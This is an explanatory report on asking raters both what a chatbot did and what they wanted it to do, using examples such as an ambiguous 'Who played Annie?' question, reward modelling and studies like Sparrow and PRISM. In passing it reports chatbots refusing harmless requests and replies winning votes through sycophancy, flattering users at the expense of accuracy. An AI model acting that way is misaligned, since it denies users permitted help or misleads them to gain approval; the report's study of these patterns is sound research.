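# Asking raters what an AI model did and what they wanted it to do: how the two answers differ and what the difference shows about alignment

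## What the two labels record

Companies that build AI chatbots train them using human judgements of their replies. Each judgement is usually a single verdict, such as which of two replies is better or how many points out of five a reply earns. But raters can also answer two narrower questions, what the chatbot did and what they wanted it to do, and the answers can differ. There is no settled name for asking both questions, and the relevant research is scattered.

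*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) illustrates ambiguity with the question "Who played Annie?" Three different actresses played her in the 1982, 1999 and 2014 screen versions. Suppose a chatbot immediately answers "Aileen Quinn", which is true of the 1982 film. A rater reading the exchange later labels what the chatbot did as "answered" and what they wanted it to do as "asked a clarifying question".

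A rater is the person who marks the reply, though a model can also fill this role. "Answered" and "asked a clarifying question" are behaviour categories, entries on a fixed list of things a reply can do. The observed label is the category that the rater judges the reply to show, and the preferred label is the category that the rater wanted in that conversation. The first is descriptive, and the second is normative because it records what the reply should have done. When the two labels differ, as they do here, the reply is a mismatch. An overall preference is a single judgement of which reply is better, or how good a reply is, and doesn't record what the reply did. If the rater had given the Annie reply two points out of five, that score might reflect the missing question, the wrong film or simply dislike of a curt answer.

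The list of categories needs care. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) has a model choose between answering, clarifying and abstaining, which is for clear questions whose answers the model does not know. One version of its instructions allows clarifying only if at least two plausible readings lead to different answers that the model can reliably give. Under that definition, whether the Annie question calls for a clarification depends on how many casts the model knows, which a rater cannot see. Categories also overlap. A chatbot might name Aileen Quinn and then ask whether the user meant a later version, so raters need either a combined category or permission to tick two.

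Immediate answers like the one in the Annie example are common. Su and Cardie put 1,000 questions to ten models, 575 of them marked as ambiguous in the dataset, and had another model, gpt-5-nano, assign the observed labels. Answer rates were typically above 95%, and even the models that asked most often did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Nobody supplied preferred labels, because Su and Cardie assumed that a model should respond to an ambiguous question by asking one back. Their figures therefore describe behaviour and are not mismatch rates (the share of labelled replies that are mismatches). The models they tested, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, but Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, found that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 also tend to answer in the first turn.

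### How preferences train a chatbot

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic procedure in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' questions. They then collect human preferences between replies and use them to train a reward model, a second model that gives any reply a single score, usually with the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns comparisons into scores. Finally, the language model generates many replies, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more likely. This procedure is now one part of a longer process that also includes training on example replies and on tasks with checkable answers.

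Lambert notes that the chosen reply in a comparison need not be correct or even good; it only has to beat the alternatives shown. Lambert also notes that much of what raters express is discarded. Anthropic's early work, for example, let raters grade their preference on an eight-point scale, then reduced the grade to a win or loss for training. In the Annie case, if both candidate replies name an actress, the rater may pick the one that adds the year, and the record won't show that the rater wanted a clarifying question.

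A preference label can still reflect what raters wanted if one of the candidate replies asks a clarifying question. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) describes how annotators compare clarifying questions with direct answers by whether the conversation ends in the answer they expected. Ties go to the direct answer, to discourage needless questions. The preference therefore carries information about the kind of reply, but the researchers, not the annotators, chose the tie rule, which partly decides when asking is worthwhile.

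### What a match leaves out

A matching pair of labels means that the chatbot gave the kind of reply the rater wanted, but the labels don't measure how good the reply was. If a chatbot responds to the Annie question by asking whether the user prefers musicals or dramas, a rater who wanted a question records a match, even if the question is unhelpful.

Dutta and colleagues measured this sort of failure with a simulated user, driven by GPT-5, that holds a fixed set of preferences and reveals one only when the chatbot asks about it or gets it wrong. When they told the chatbot, GPT-5.4, to ask for clarification whenever it detected ambiguity, wrong assumptions on general-knowledge questions fell from 0.81 to 0.28 per conversation. But conversations grew from 1.9 turns to 4.2, because the model kept repeating questions or asking irrelevant ones. The share of conversations with no wrong assumption,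 no repeated question and no irrelevant question dropped from about 32% to 25%. On a set of charting tasks, the same instruction raised that share from about 20% to 30%. Someone who had only the labels could not tell that the instruction improved this share on the charting tasks and reduced it on the general-knowledge questions.

Even a sensible clarifying question may lead people to check later replies less carefully. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing earbuds or an apartment. For half of them, the assistant asked two clarifying questions before replying. Two of the three replies that each person received broke a requirement stated in the task. People who had answered the questions felt better understood and were more satisfied, but they spent less time checking the replies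 and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones. They were also more likely to accept a fault in a part of the decision that a question had touched on. Their replies were also tailored to their answers, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of being asked. A rater labelling the opening turn of such a conversation could sincerely record that the assistant did what they wanted, before any of these effects appeared.

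A mismatch, for its part, does not prove that the reply was bad. Perhaps the user had the 1982 film in mind all along.

### Gaps that are easy to confuse with a mismatch

A second rater, who has heard only of the 1982 film, may put "answered" for both labels, in which case the two raters disagree. A mismatch is a difference between one rater's two labels, so a whole panel could agree and all record the same mismatch.

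Other research compares the preferences a model reports with the choices it makes. Economists have long separated people's stated preferences from their revealed ones, and Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, applied the distinction to language models. They asked a model about a general principle, such as whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, then gave it concrete cases. They counted a deviation when the principle behind its choice in a case differed from the one it had endorsed. Their method takes both the stated preference and the choice from the model, whereas the two labels compare the model's behaviour with what the rater wanted. If a chatbot reports a policy of guessing at ambiguous questions, and then guesses, its behaviour is consistent with its stated preference, but a rater who wanted a clarifying question still records a mismatch.

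*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) shows how researchers can recover a preference from choices. Yamin and colleagues asked models to estimate the probability that a patient had a disease and, separately, to decide whether to call the patient ill, call the patient well, or defer. From many such pairs, they estimated how heavily each model weighed a missed illness against a false alarm. Suppose there is no deferral or random noise, and the probability of illness is p. Calling the patient ill then has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm, and calling the patient well has an expected cost of p times the cost of a miss. A model whose decisions flip at p = 0.2 is therefore acting as if a miss were 0.8/0.2, or four, times as costly as a false alarm. Yamin and colleagues then asked the models to state their own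 cost ratios, and all of them struggled to describe the ratios that best explained their decisions.

The size of such a gap depends a good deal on how researchers ask. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared the value rankings that 24 models stated with the rankings implied by their choices in dilemmas. When the models could answer "depends" or "equal preference" to the abstract questions, the correlation between the two rankings rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for one large Llama model. When they could also give those answers in the dilemmas, the correlations for many models fell to around zero or below. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, raise the more basic objection to Gu and colleagues that a choice about an imaginary trolley is still hypothetical. In their own study, they made 20 models carry out the tasks the models picked.

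Both criticisms apply to raters. If a form requires a preferred label, a rater who doesn't much care will still give one. The preferred label is also a stated preference, since the rater reports a wish without having to live with the result. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of only about 0.4 between the values people reported in a questionnaire and the values behind their choices in realistic scenarios. For ten language models, the correlation was about 0.3.

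The remaining source of confusion is the difference between replies that people like and replies that they would write. Had a friend asked about Annie, the rater might well have said "Aileen Quinn" and left it there, while still wanting a chatbot to check. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, call this the Turing-test gap, after Alan Turing's proposal to test whether people can tell a machine's replies from a person's. They start with the distribution of replies y that people write to a prompt x, which they call p_H, and reweight it by how much people like each reply:

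p_P(y | x) ∝ p_H(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Here r is a score for how much people prefer the reply, and a smaller β gives preference more weight. The gap is the average over prompts of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between p_H and p_P, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It is zero only if people like all the human replies to a prompt equally. In an invented example, suppose 70% of people would name an actress, 30% would ask which version, and preference gives asking four times the weight of naming an actress. The reweighted shares are then about 37% and 63%, so a model that fitted those preferences perfectly would ask about twice as often as people do.

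Yuan and colleagues tested the idea on answers from Reddit and StackExchange, which people had both written and voted on. They trained two fairly small models (7 and 8 billion parameters), giving extra weight to the popular answers. Compared with equal weighting, this made the models fit human preferences better but assign lower probability to human answers they had not seen. Favouring the unpopular answers also lowered that probability, and so did shuffling the weights at random, in all forty runs. The drop therefore comes from uneven weighting itself, not from anything particular about what people like.

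Ordinary preference training had more mixed results. It moved the generated replies away from human ones in every setting where the model had first learned to imitate human answers, but closer to them in three of four settings where it had not. In practice, this means that asking raters "What should the chatbot have done?" yields a preferred label, but asking "What would you have said?" does not.

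### Where the three positions part

There are three views on how to use raters' judgements. The first is that an overall preference is enough, because a rater who wanted a clarifying question will tend to favour the reply that asks one, and, as Lambert notes, recognising a good reply is far easier than producing one. The second is that raters should report behaviour and wishes separately, because an overall judgement mixes what the reply did with whether the rater welcomed it. The third is that reported wishes are the wrong standard, and developers should compare behaviour with something else, such as a written specification (a developer's published or internal rules for how its model should behave) or the user's real interests.

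Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, doubt that choices between replies reveal how a person wants the system to behave when that person holds several priorities at once. Such a person may care about something that no single comparison brings out, or may be too torn to answer decisively. Labelling what the model did separately from what the rater wanted helps with the first problem but may not help with the second, since a rater can be just as torn between wanting a quick answer and wanting to be asked a question first. Separate labels also assume that raters can describe what a reply did without being swayed by whether they liked it. If they can't, the label for what the model did partly records their approval or annoyance.

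The other dispute is about why a rater's wish should count at all. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes several answers. If raters merely extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, the designers may overrule any label they think wrong. If raters supply evidence, for instance about what a wider community believes, it is irrational for designers to ignore it, but they can weigh it against other evidence. A preferred label binds designers who disagree with it only if raters have some authority of their own.

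## The case for a single preference judgement

Asking raters only which of two replies is better is quick, and nobody has to list behaviours first. That helps because people often can't say in advance what makes a reply good. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann et al., 2025) gives the example of whether a chatbot should be polite or casual. It also points out that picking the friendlier of two replies is often easier than scoring every reply's friendliness on a consistent scale.

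Lists of behaviour categories also leave out behaviours that nobody anticipated. For example, flawed personality training at one point made OpenAI's models mention goblins far too often. Hardly anyone would have thought to include "mentions goblins" as a category, but a rater who found the goblins tiresome could have picked the other reply, provided it had none.

Raters seem comfortable judging which model is better overall. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in Britain and the United States talk to two anonymous models side by side, on a topic of their choice, and then say which did better overall and on four narrower dimensions. Only 10% of the overall verdicts were ties, compared with 65% of those on trust, ethics and safety. Some of the ties in that category probably came from conversations in which safety never came up. All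 three researchers work at Prolific, which recruited the participants through its own platform. The company sells access to human raters, so it gains if human judgements look valuable.

A single verdict also lets the person who had the conversation decide how much each quality matters. According to Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, a later report on the same project through June 2026, about 17% of votes with a clear winner went to a model the rater had marked as worse on at least one dimension. If raters gave only separate scores, whoever combined them would have to decide how much accuracy a friendlier tone is worth.

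### What a comparison leaves open

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if reply A has the score r_A and reply B the score r_B, the probability that a rater picks A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

Equal scores give each option a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises that chance to about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the votes as closely as possible.

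The probability that a rater prefers reply B to reply A depends only on the difference between the replies' scores, r_B − r_A. Adding the same number c to both scores doesn't change that difference, so scores of 2 and 1 fit the votes exactly as well as scores of −7 and −8. Because raters compare replies to the same question, c can differ from one question to the next. So we can't tell from the votes whether the winning reply was what the rater wanted or just less bad than the other one.

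In the Annie case, suppose the two candidate replies are "Aileen Quinn" and "Aileen Quinn played Annie in the 1982 film", but every rater wanted the model to ask which version they meant. If three quarters of them pick the longer reply, its score is ln 3, or about 1.1 points, higher than the other's. Reinforcement learning then favours direct answers that include the year. With separate labels for what the model did and what raters wanted, both replies would have counted as mismatches.

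If a clarifying question is also among the candidates, and raters prefer it to the better direct answer four times out of five, it scores another 1.4 points higher (ln 4), and training pushes the chatbot towards asking. But candidates often come from the chatbot itself. The models that asked most in Su and Cardie's tests did so 5% of the time. At that rate, two independent replies to an ambiguous question would include a clarifying question only about 10% of the time (1 − 0.95²). Developers can write clarifying questions themselves or prompt a model for them, but only if they already suspect that raters might want one.

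A defender of the single question can answer that a reward model learns from many conversations. If raters prefer clarifying questions in other conversations, the model may give one a high score for Annie too. The unknown constant c is also harmless in training, which makes a chatbot favour replies that score higher than its other replies to the same question. Adding c to all the scores doesn't change the differences between them. The constant matters only when someone wants to know how often the chatbot did what people wanted.

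Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide a real example in *LLMAdBench*. They put the same advertisement at four positions in a chatbot's answer and had people compare the versions in pairs. They fitted a form of the Bradley-Terry model that allows for ties, then scaled the four scores to sum to one, so four scores of 0.25 would mean no preference. When the ad was labelled "sponsored", the version with the ad at the end of the answer scored highest, at 0.364. But every version contained an ad, so the scores could be the same whether raters welcomed or detested the ad in every position.

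A "both are bad" button recovers a little of this, though it doesn't record what the rater wanted instead. Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors chat with two anonymous models and vote for one, has offered that option. Such votes are awkward to analyse, and *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) left them out along with ordinary ties.

### Recovering behaviours from the text

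Defenders of the single question add that researchers don't need to ask raters what a reply did, because they can check the text themselves. Li and colleagues made an early attempt at this with about 5,200 pairs of replies, nearly all with votes from Chatbot Arena visitors. They had GPT-4-Turbo assess the replies on 29 properties, such as friendliness, and fitted a logistic regression to see which were associated with winning. Voters disliked replies that admitted a limitation and liked replies that supported their own views. When a request was unclear, clarifying the user's intent was among the three properties they favoured most.

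So votes can reveal a wish for clarification, as long as some of the replies clarify. The evidence on this is thin, however. Only 459 requests were unclear. When four of the researchers checked GPT-4-Turbo's ratings on 50 samples, only six of the ratings concerned clarification, and the researchers agreed with five of them. The fitted models matched 78% of the human votes, but it isn't clear whether those votes were separate from the ones used to fit the models.

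*Feedback Forensics* turns this kind of analysis into a general tool. A language model picks which of two replies shows more of some trait, and the tool compares its picks with the human votes. The main measure, strength, is the product of two numbers:

strength = relevance × kappa

Relevance is the share of pairs in which the trait separates the two replies. Kappa is agreement beyond chance, which here equals 2 × (agreement − 0.5). Suppose one reply is more of a refusal than the other in 10% of pairs, and voters pick that reply a quarter of the time. Kappa is then −0.5, and strength, the product of relevance and kappa, is −0.05. Findeis and colleagues measured the same strength for refusals in 10,000 Chatbot Arena conversations from 2024. A trait that separated half of all pairs would also have a strength of −0.05 if voters picked the reply with more of it 45% of the time. A rare behaviour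 that people strongly dislike can therefore look the same as a common one that they mildly dislike, unless relevance and kappa are reported alongside strength.

In the same conversations, the traits most strongly associated with winning were structured formatting (0.17) and length (0.16). Ending with a follow-up question was slightly associated with losing (−0.03). Findeis and colleagues caution that these are correlations, and that voters may not have meant to encourage any of the traits. The figure for follow-up questions doesn't contradict Li and colleagues' finding about clarification, because a follow-up question may offer further help after a complete answer, and the average includes both clear and unclear requests.

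An analyst has to think of making that split, so someone still has to list the behaviours, but after the voting instead of before. This is an advantage because the analyst can revise the list without going back to the raters, or apply it to another dataset, such as PRISM, where raters discussing contested topics leaned towards more polite language.

A language model can also write the list. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) gave a model pairs of replies and the votes on them, asked it for principles that would explain the votes, and kept the principles that best helped a model reproduce those votes. As a test, they reversed the majority verdicts on 648 pairs. With principles drawn from half of the reversed verdicts, a model reproduced 61% of the other half, compared with 34% without them. They describe such a list as a lossy and non-unique summary,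 so a different list might explain the same votes equally well.

Prolific's attempts to predict votes suggest that these explanations leave out a lot. Its predictors used features of each conversation, including length, hedging, flattery and a language model's ratings of quality. They picked the winner about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Having a language model read both replies and name the winner changed accuracy by only about one percentage point.

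Prolific then showed a model the votes, asked it to explain them, and turned the explanations into new features, such as whether a reply commits to a recommendation. When Prolific had the replies scored on those features without revealing the winners, its predictions became 1.4 points worse. A plausible explanation from a model that already knows how a rater voted is therefore weak evidence of the rater's reasons.

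The predictors got a third of the votes wrong. Raters may have responded to something that the features missed, or they might choose differently on another day, and Prolific has not yet run the repeat test that could separate the two explanations. Prolific suggests that 66% may be a natural ceiling because a single factor explains 65% of the variance in raters' five answers. There is no clear reason for those numbers to match, since a coin toss gets half of the votes right while explaining none of the variance. The factor is better evidence for asking a single question, because raters mostly recorded one general impression and their narrower verdicts partly repeated it.

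Going back to the text of the replies can still expose a problem with the votes. In Prolific's data, each standard deviation of extra sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice) multiplied a reply's odds of winning by 1.33, or by 1.12 after Prolific allowed for some models being stronger overall. A reward model trained on the raw votes could learn to favour flattery, and developers who had measured the effect could try to correct for it. Such findings don't always hold for other sets of votes. Longer replies did slightly worse in Prolific's data, but greater length was among the traits most associated with winning in the 2024 Chatbot Arena votes.

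### Would narrower questions add much?

Researchers often prefer comparisons to ratings of single replies because they expect raters to agree more. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this with 33 graduate students and 720 pairs of replies from an Anthropic dataset. Each student rated replies one at a time from 1 to 5 and, on another occasion, chose between the same replies in pairs. Two students judged each pair.

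Direct comparisons were not clearly more reliable than single ratings. Kappa between students was 0.40 for the direct choices and 0.38 when Dsouza and Kovatchev worked out preferences from the ratings. Ratings also show whether both options scored high or low. Comparisons lose this information, since scores of 2 and 1 produce the same winner as scores of 5 and 4.

However, the two formats often gave different results for the same student. The preference implied by a student's ratings matched that student's direct choice only 60% of the time, or 88% if "no preference" counts as compatible with either reply. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the two tasks may measure different things. They could be right, but no student did the same task twice, so some of the difference may come from students changing their minds. The instructions also deliberately left "quality" undefined, so students could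 judge by different standards each time.

Ai and colleagues' advertising study tests more directly whether narrower questions add anything. Its raters gave an overall preference for each pair and also answered five specific questions about it. The table shows how often the winner on each question was also the overall winner, leaving out ties.

| Question | Ad without a label | Ad labelled as sponsored |
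|---|---|---|
| Which version reads more naturally? | 97% | 97% |
| Which better preserves the usefulness of the answer? | 96% | 82% |
| Which feels more trustworthy and less manipulative? | 97% | 94% |
| Which ad would you be more likely to click? | 75% | 79% |
| Which ad is easier to notice? | 30% | 33% |

For naturalness and trustworthiness, the overall preference was nearly a substitute for the specific question. Raters answered all the questions about a pair together, so a general impression may have influenced their specific answers and made them match the overall preference more often. The main exception was how noticeable the ad was, which the instructions defined as neither good nor bad. The version with the more noticeable ad usually lost overall. A defender of the single question could reply that noticeability can be judged from the ad's position, which is plain from the text,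 since raters overwhelmingly found an unlabelled ad easiest to notice at the very start.

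## The case for asking about behaviour and wishes separately

If a chatbot's reply opens with an advertisement, any reader can see that, but they can't tell from the text whether the user wanted the ad somewhere else or wanted no ad at all. An overall score doesn't show this either, because it depends on both what the reply did and how the rater felt about it, and nobody can recover both from one number.

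Asking raters separately what a chatbot did and what they wanted it to do identifies both the behaviour to change and the behaviour that should replace it. Suppose one chatbot keeps refusing harmless requests, and another answers ambiguous questions without checking what the user meant. For the first, raters would mark "refused" and say that they wanted "answered". For the second, they would mark "answered" and say that they wanted "asked a clarifying question". Average scores wouldn't reveal this difference if both chatbots averaged three points out of five, and neither would counting mismatches if raters recorded 20 in every 100 replies for both.

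Medical researchers have used paired questions in this way. *Patient participation in decisions about disease modifying anti-rheumatic drugs* asked patients both who had decided about their treatment and who should decide. Both questions had the same five answers, from "The rheumatologist" (1) to "Me alone" (5), and the difference was meant to show whether a patient had too little say, enough or too much. The sign of the difference is easy to misread, though. The researchers report subtracting the perceived score from the preferred one and counting a negative result as too little participation, but on their scale a negative result means the patient had more say than they wanted. This may only be a slip in the write-up, but a developer who made the same mistake when analysing ratings would change a chatbot's behaviour in the wrong direction. Categories such as refusing and asking have no natural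 order, so it is safer to report both answers than a plus or minus sign.

A rater can also use the preferred label to name a behaviour that none of the candidate replies showed, such as asking a clarifying question when both replies about Annie were direct answers. Developers who rely on comparisons can instead make the candidates more varied. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), models' default replies are so alike that they limit what developers can learn from people's choices, and a sampling method designed to produce contrasting replies helps. But a varied set can still leave out the behaviour that the rater wanted. The label, for its part, only identifies a kind of reply, so someone still has to write a good question about Annie before a chatbot can learn from it.

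### How things are and how they should be

Research on cultures offers a large precedent for asking both questions. The Global Leadership and Organizational Behavior Effectiveness project (GLOBE) surveyed more than 17,000 middle managers in 62 cultures and measured nine dimensions of culture, each both as it is and as it should be. It defines uncertainty avoidance, for example, as the extent to which a society relies, and should rely, on norms, rules and procedures to make the future less unpredictable. For another dimension, power distance, GLOBE asked managers whether powerful people in their society try to increase or decrease their social distance from the less powerful, and then what powerful people should try to do, using the same seven-point scale.

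The researchers expected the two sets of answers to rise and fall together, since people who value something would presumably build a society that has it. Instead, seven of the nine correlations were significantly negative, ranging from −0.26 for assertiveness to −0.62 for uncertainty avoidance (listed in Maseland and van Hoorn, 2009, *Explaining the negative correlation between values and practices*). The correlation for power distance, the dimension in the example above, was −0.43. Only gender egalitarianism had a significant positive correlation, at 0.32.

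So anyone who had tried to infer the managers' wishes from their descriptions would usually have got the direction wrong, which is a good reason to ask for both. But a correlation doesn't measure the size of the gaps between them. If every society wanted exactly one point more than it had, the correlation would be a perfect 1 despite a gap in every society.

Maseland and van Hoorn use bread to explain the negative correlations. If a government destroys bread, people will say that their leaders should increase the supply. If it then floods the country with bread, the same people will say that it should cut back, even though their underlying taste for bread hasn't changed. The survey has measured what economists call a marginal preference, which is how much people want a bit more of something given how much they already have.

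The same could be true of preferred labels. Someone whose chatbot has asked clarifying questions all morning may want it to simply name an actress, while someone it has repeatedly misunderstood may want it to check. This is not much of a problem for a developer deciding what to fix next, but labels collected on one version of a chatbot may not suit the next version, especially if the developer has acted on them.

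Maseland and van Hoorn suggest asking people to choose between complete situations, such as four imaginary societies with different amounts of freedom and equality, instead of between changes to their present situation. Asking raters for a preferred label already does this in part, because a label such as "asked a clarifying question" describes a whole kind of reply, whereas "should ask more questions" describes a change.

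Their explanation remains disputed. Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2010), in *Negative practice–value correlations in the GLOBE data*, find it credible but list several alternatives. One is the order of the questions. GLOBE first asked managers how things are, which may have led them to answer the "should be" questions relative to that starting point. Another is that people unhappy with their society may have chosen extreme answers to both questions and so dominated the averages. Taras and colleagues recommend varying the order, which would be easy to do with raters too.

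The psychologist Geert Hofstede raised a more damaging objection, that people can't describe their society independently of their values. Maseland and van Hoorn reply that this would make the two answers differ but wouldn't make them correlate negatively. Their reply seems too quick, because people who hold their society to a high standard may mark it down for falling short, so a high "should be" rating would go with a low "as is" rating. If raters do this to chatbots, the observed label partly reflects their wishes.

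### Different instructions for each label

Work on labelling text suggests that the two questions need different kinds of instructions. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive labelling, which invites people to apply their own views, from prescriptive labelling, which has them apply one view set out in guidelines. So far in this report, a descriptive question has meant one that asks what a reply did, but the paper's "descriptive" labelling surveys what the labellers believe.

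Three groups of 20 people judged the same 200 Twitter posts. The first group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The second answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" using detailed guidelines. The third answered the same question as the second, but with only a short definition. Agreement beyond chance (kappa) was 0.20 in the first group, 0.78 in the second and 0.15 in the third.

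None of the groups said what anyone should have done about the posts, so the study did not compare the two labels, but its results bear on how to collect them. For the observed label, developers want raters to share a definition of, say, a refusal, and disagreement suggests that somebody has misread the reply or that the definition is unclear. The third group's results suggest that a short definition may not be enough. For the preferred label, two raters can both be right when one wants a clarifying question about Annie and the other wants a name. Guidelines that produced high agreement on this label would defeat its purpose, because raters would be reporting the developer's wishes instead of their own.

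The distinction also matters when combining answers. A majority vote is a reasonable way to remove mistakes about what the reply did, but it discards the minority's wishes when the question is what people wanted. Röttger and colleagues warn against using it for labels that are meant to record a range of beliefs.

### Early versions in chatbot research

For Sparrow, a research chatbot, DeepMind collected raters' judgements about rules separately from their preferences. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes 23 rules for the chatbot, such as "Do not offer financial advice". In one task, raters saw a single rule, tried to lead the chatbot into breaking it, and then recorded whether it had. In another, they picked the best of several possible replies.

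Glaese and colleagues trained a reward model on each kind of judgement. The rule model took a conversation and a rule and estimated the probability that the chatbot had broken it. The preference model scored how much people would like a reply. During reinforcement learning, they put the two scores on a common scale and added them together, along with rewards for replies that were valid and concise. Sparrow could also generate eight replies and show the user the one with the highest value of

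[e^p / (e^p + e^m)] × (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ)^(1/n)

Here p is the reply's preference score, m is the average preference score, and each f is the estimated probability that the reply follows one of the n rules. In an invented case with two rules, a reply that scores one point above average but has a 90% chance of following the first rule and a 20% chance of following the second might get 0.73 × √(0.9 × 0.2), or about 0.31. An average reply with a 90% chance of following each rule gets 0.5 × √(0.9 × 0.9) = 0.45, so it ranks higher.

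Keeping the two judgements separate helped. When Glaese and colleagues trained the chatbot on preferences alone, people liked its replies much more, but it also broke more rules. It broke fewer when they rewarded both preferences and rule-following and included conversations designed to provoke violations. When raters tried to make the final version break a particular rule, it did so in 8% of conversations. Some rules still had high violation rates, and Glaese and colleagues suspected that raters who had never done the rules task were choosing rule-breaking replies without realising it.

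DeepMind set the rules for its chatbot Sparrow. Raters reported whether Sparrow had broken a rule, but not whether they wanted it to follow that rule. A rater who would have welcomed financial advice from Sparrow still had to mark it as a violation.

Another part of the study came closer to comparing observed and preferred labels. Before seeing any replies, raters answered "Should the AI search the internet to support its response?", which in effect gave a preferred label with two options. The observed label needed no rater, because Sparrow's output showed whether it had displayed evidence from a search. The two labels matched on more than 90% of 631 turns. On 7%, raters wanted evidence and got none, which leaves less than 3% where they got evidence they hadn't wanted, so the mismatches were mostly cases of searching too little.

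The 7% also needs careful interpretation, because in about half of those cases raters changed their minds once they saw Sparrow's reply and agreed that evidence wouldn't have been useful. In others, Sparrow had rightly declined to answer a question, such as a medical one, or its search had found nothing good. Raters who say what they want before seeing the reply can't be influenced by it, but they may guess poorly what a good reply would look like. Asking before the reply and asking after it measure slightly different things, so a designer has to pick one or do both.

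The search result also gives some support to the single question. Glaese and colleagues trained Sparrow when to search using overall preferences between four replies, two with evidence and two without, rather than the answers to "Should the AI search". When designers know which behaviour is at stake and include it among the candidates, comparisons can teach the model that behaviour. The separate label let them find out how well this had worked.

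Two years later, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) paired general wishes with ratings of actual conversations on a much larger scale. Its 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, first completed a survey, and most then talked to some of 21 language models. In the survey, they moved a slider between "Strongly disagree" and "Strongly agree" for statements such as "It is important that an AI language model produces factual and informative responses". After each conversation, they rated how well their highest-rated reply from the first turn had performed on the same qualities, from "Performed very poorly" to "Performed very well". They also rated how much each quality had mattered to their choice, through statements such as "I chose this response because it was well-written".

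These answers can't be treated as observed and preferred labels for the same reply, because people reported what was important to them once, before any conversation, and judged performance only for a reply they already liked best. Subtracting one answer from the other doesn't make sense either. On average, people rated reflecting their own values at 54 out of 100 for importance and 74 for performance. This doesn't mean the models reflected people's values too much, since someone can find a quality only moderately important and still think a reply did well on it. A gap can be measured only if both questions are about the same thing, such as which behaviour the reply showed and which it should have shown.

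The priorities people stated beforehand correlated only weakly with how they later rated performance or explained their choices. Kirk and colleagues offer several possible reasons, including that people may find it hard to state their wishes in the abstract, and that someone who cares about safety may have had only conversations in which nothing dangerous came up. Whatever the reason, a general survey is a poor substitute for asking what the person wanted in the conversation at hand. PRISM's request for feedback on each conversation did include an open question about this, "Hypothetically, what would an ideal interaction for you look like here?" The feedback averaged 29 words. People can use it to describe wishes that no list contains, but someone has to sort the responses into categories before counting anything.

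### Choosing the categories

Raters seem to agree more when asked about specific, concrete categories than about broad ones. Glaese and colleagues had raters judge the same conversations against specific rules and against one general rule about harmful statements. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.53 on whether the chatbot had broken any specific rule and 0.37 on whether it had broken the general one.

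But finer distinctions can also lower agreement. In *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026), three AI models (Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6-sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro) labelled records of AI agents at work, using a list of categories with three levels of detail. Their agreement was 0.76 for the broadest categories, 0.71 for the middle level and 0.65 for the finest. The two findings are compatible, because replacing a vague question with several clear ones removes some of the guesswork, whereas dividing a clear category into very similar ones gives labellers new ways to differ. These three figures measure agreement between models only, so people might find the fine distinctions easier or harder.

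The two-label design also has a problem of its own, which is that adding categories leaves fewer examples of each kind of mismatch. With k categories, there are k × (k − 1) kinds of mismatch, which makes 20 for five categories and 132 for twelve. If 200 out of 1,000 replies are mismatches, there are an average of ten examples of each kind with five categories and fewer than two with twelve. Designers can reduce this problem by nesting fine categories inside broad ones, since they can merge labels later but can't split them without going back to the replies.

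The next choice is whether a rater may tick more than one category. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), a study of AI companions talking with vulnerable people, used 300 exchanges labelled by its own authors. Agreement between two of them was 0.66 when they compared only the main label for each turn, and 0.81 when they counted overlaps with secondary labels. The second test is easier to pass, but the rise suggests that many of their disagreements were about which of two behaviours was the main one. Raters would have the same problem with a reply that names Aileen Quinn and then asks which film the user meant.

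If a rater ticks two preferred labels, it is unclear whether they wanted the chatbot to do both, such as name an actress and ask a question, or would have been happy with either. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) compares forced choice, where a rater picks one option, with asking for every reasonable option, and argues that forced choice captures less when the task is underspecified. The better instruction for preferred labels is probably "tick every kind of reply that would have been fine", with a separate category for replies that do two things at once. A reply then counts as a mismatch if its behaviour is not one the rater ticked as acceptable.

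Some raters won't mind what the chatbot does, and the form should let them say so. It should offer "no preference" separately from "not applicable", which PRISM let people choose when they rated performance. A rater may decide that it doesn't matter whether the chatbot asked about Annie, which is different from rating a conversation where there was nothing to clarify. Tired raters may use either option to finish sooner.

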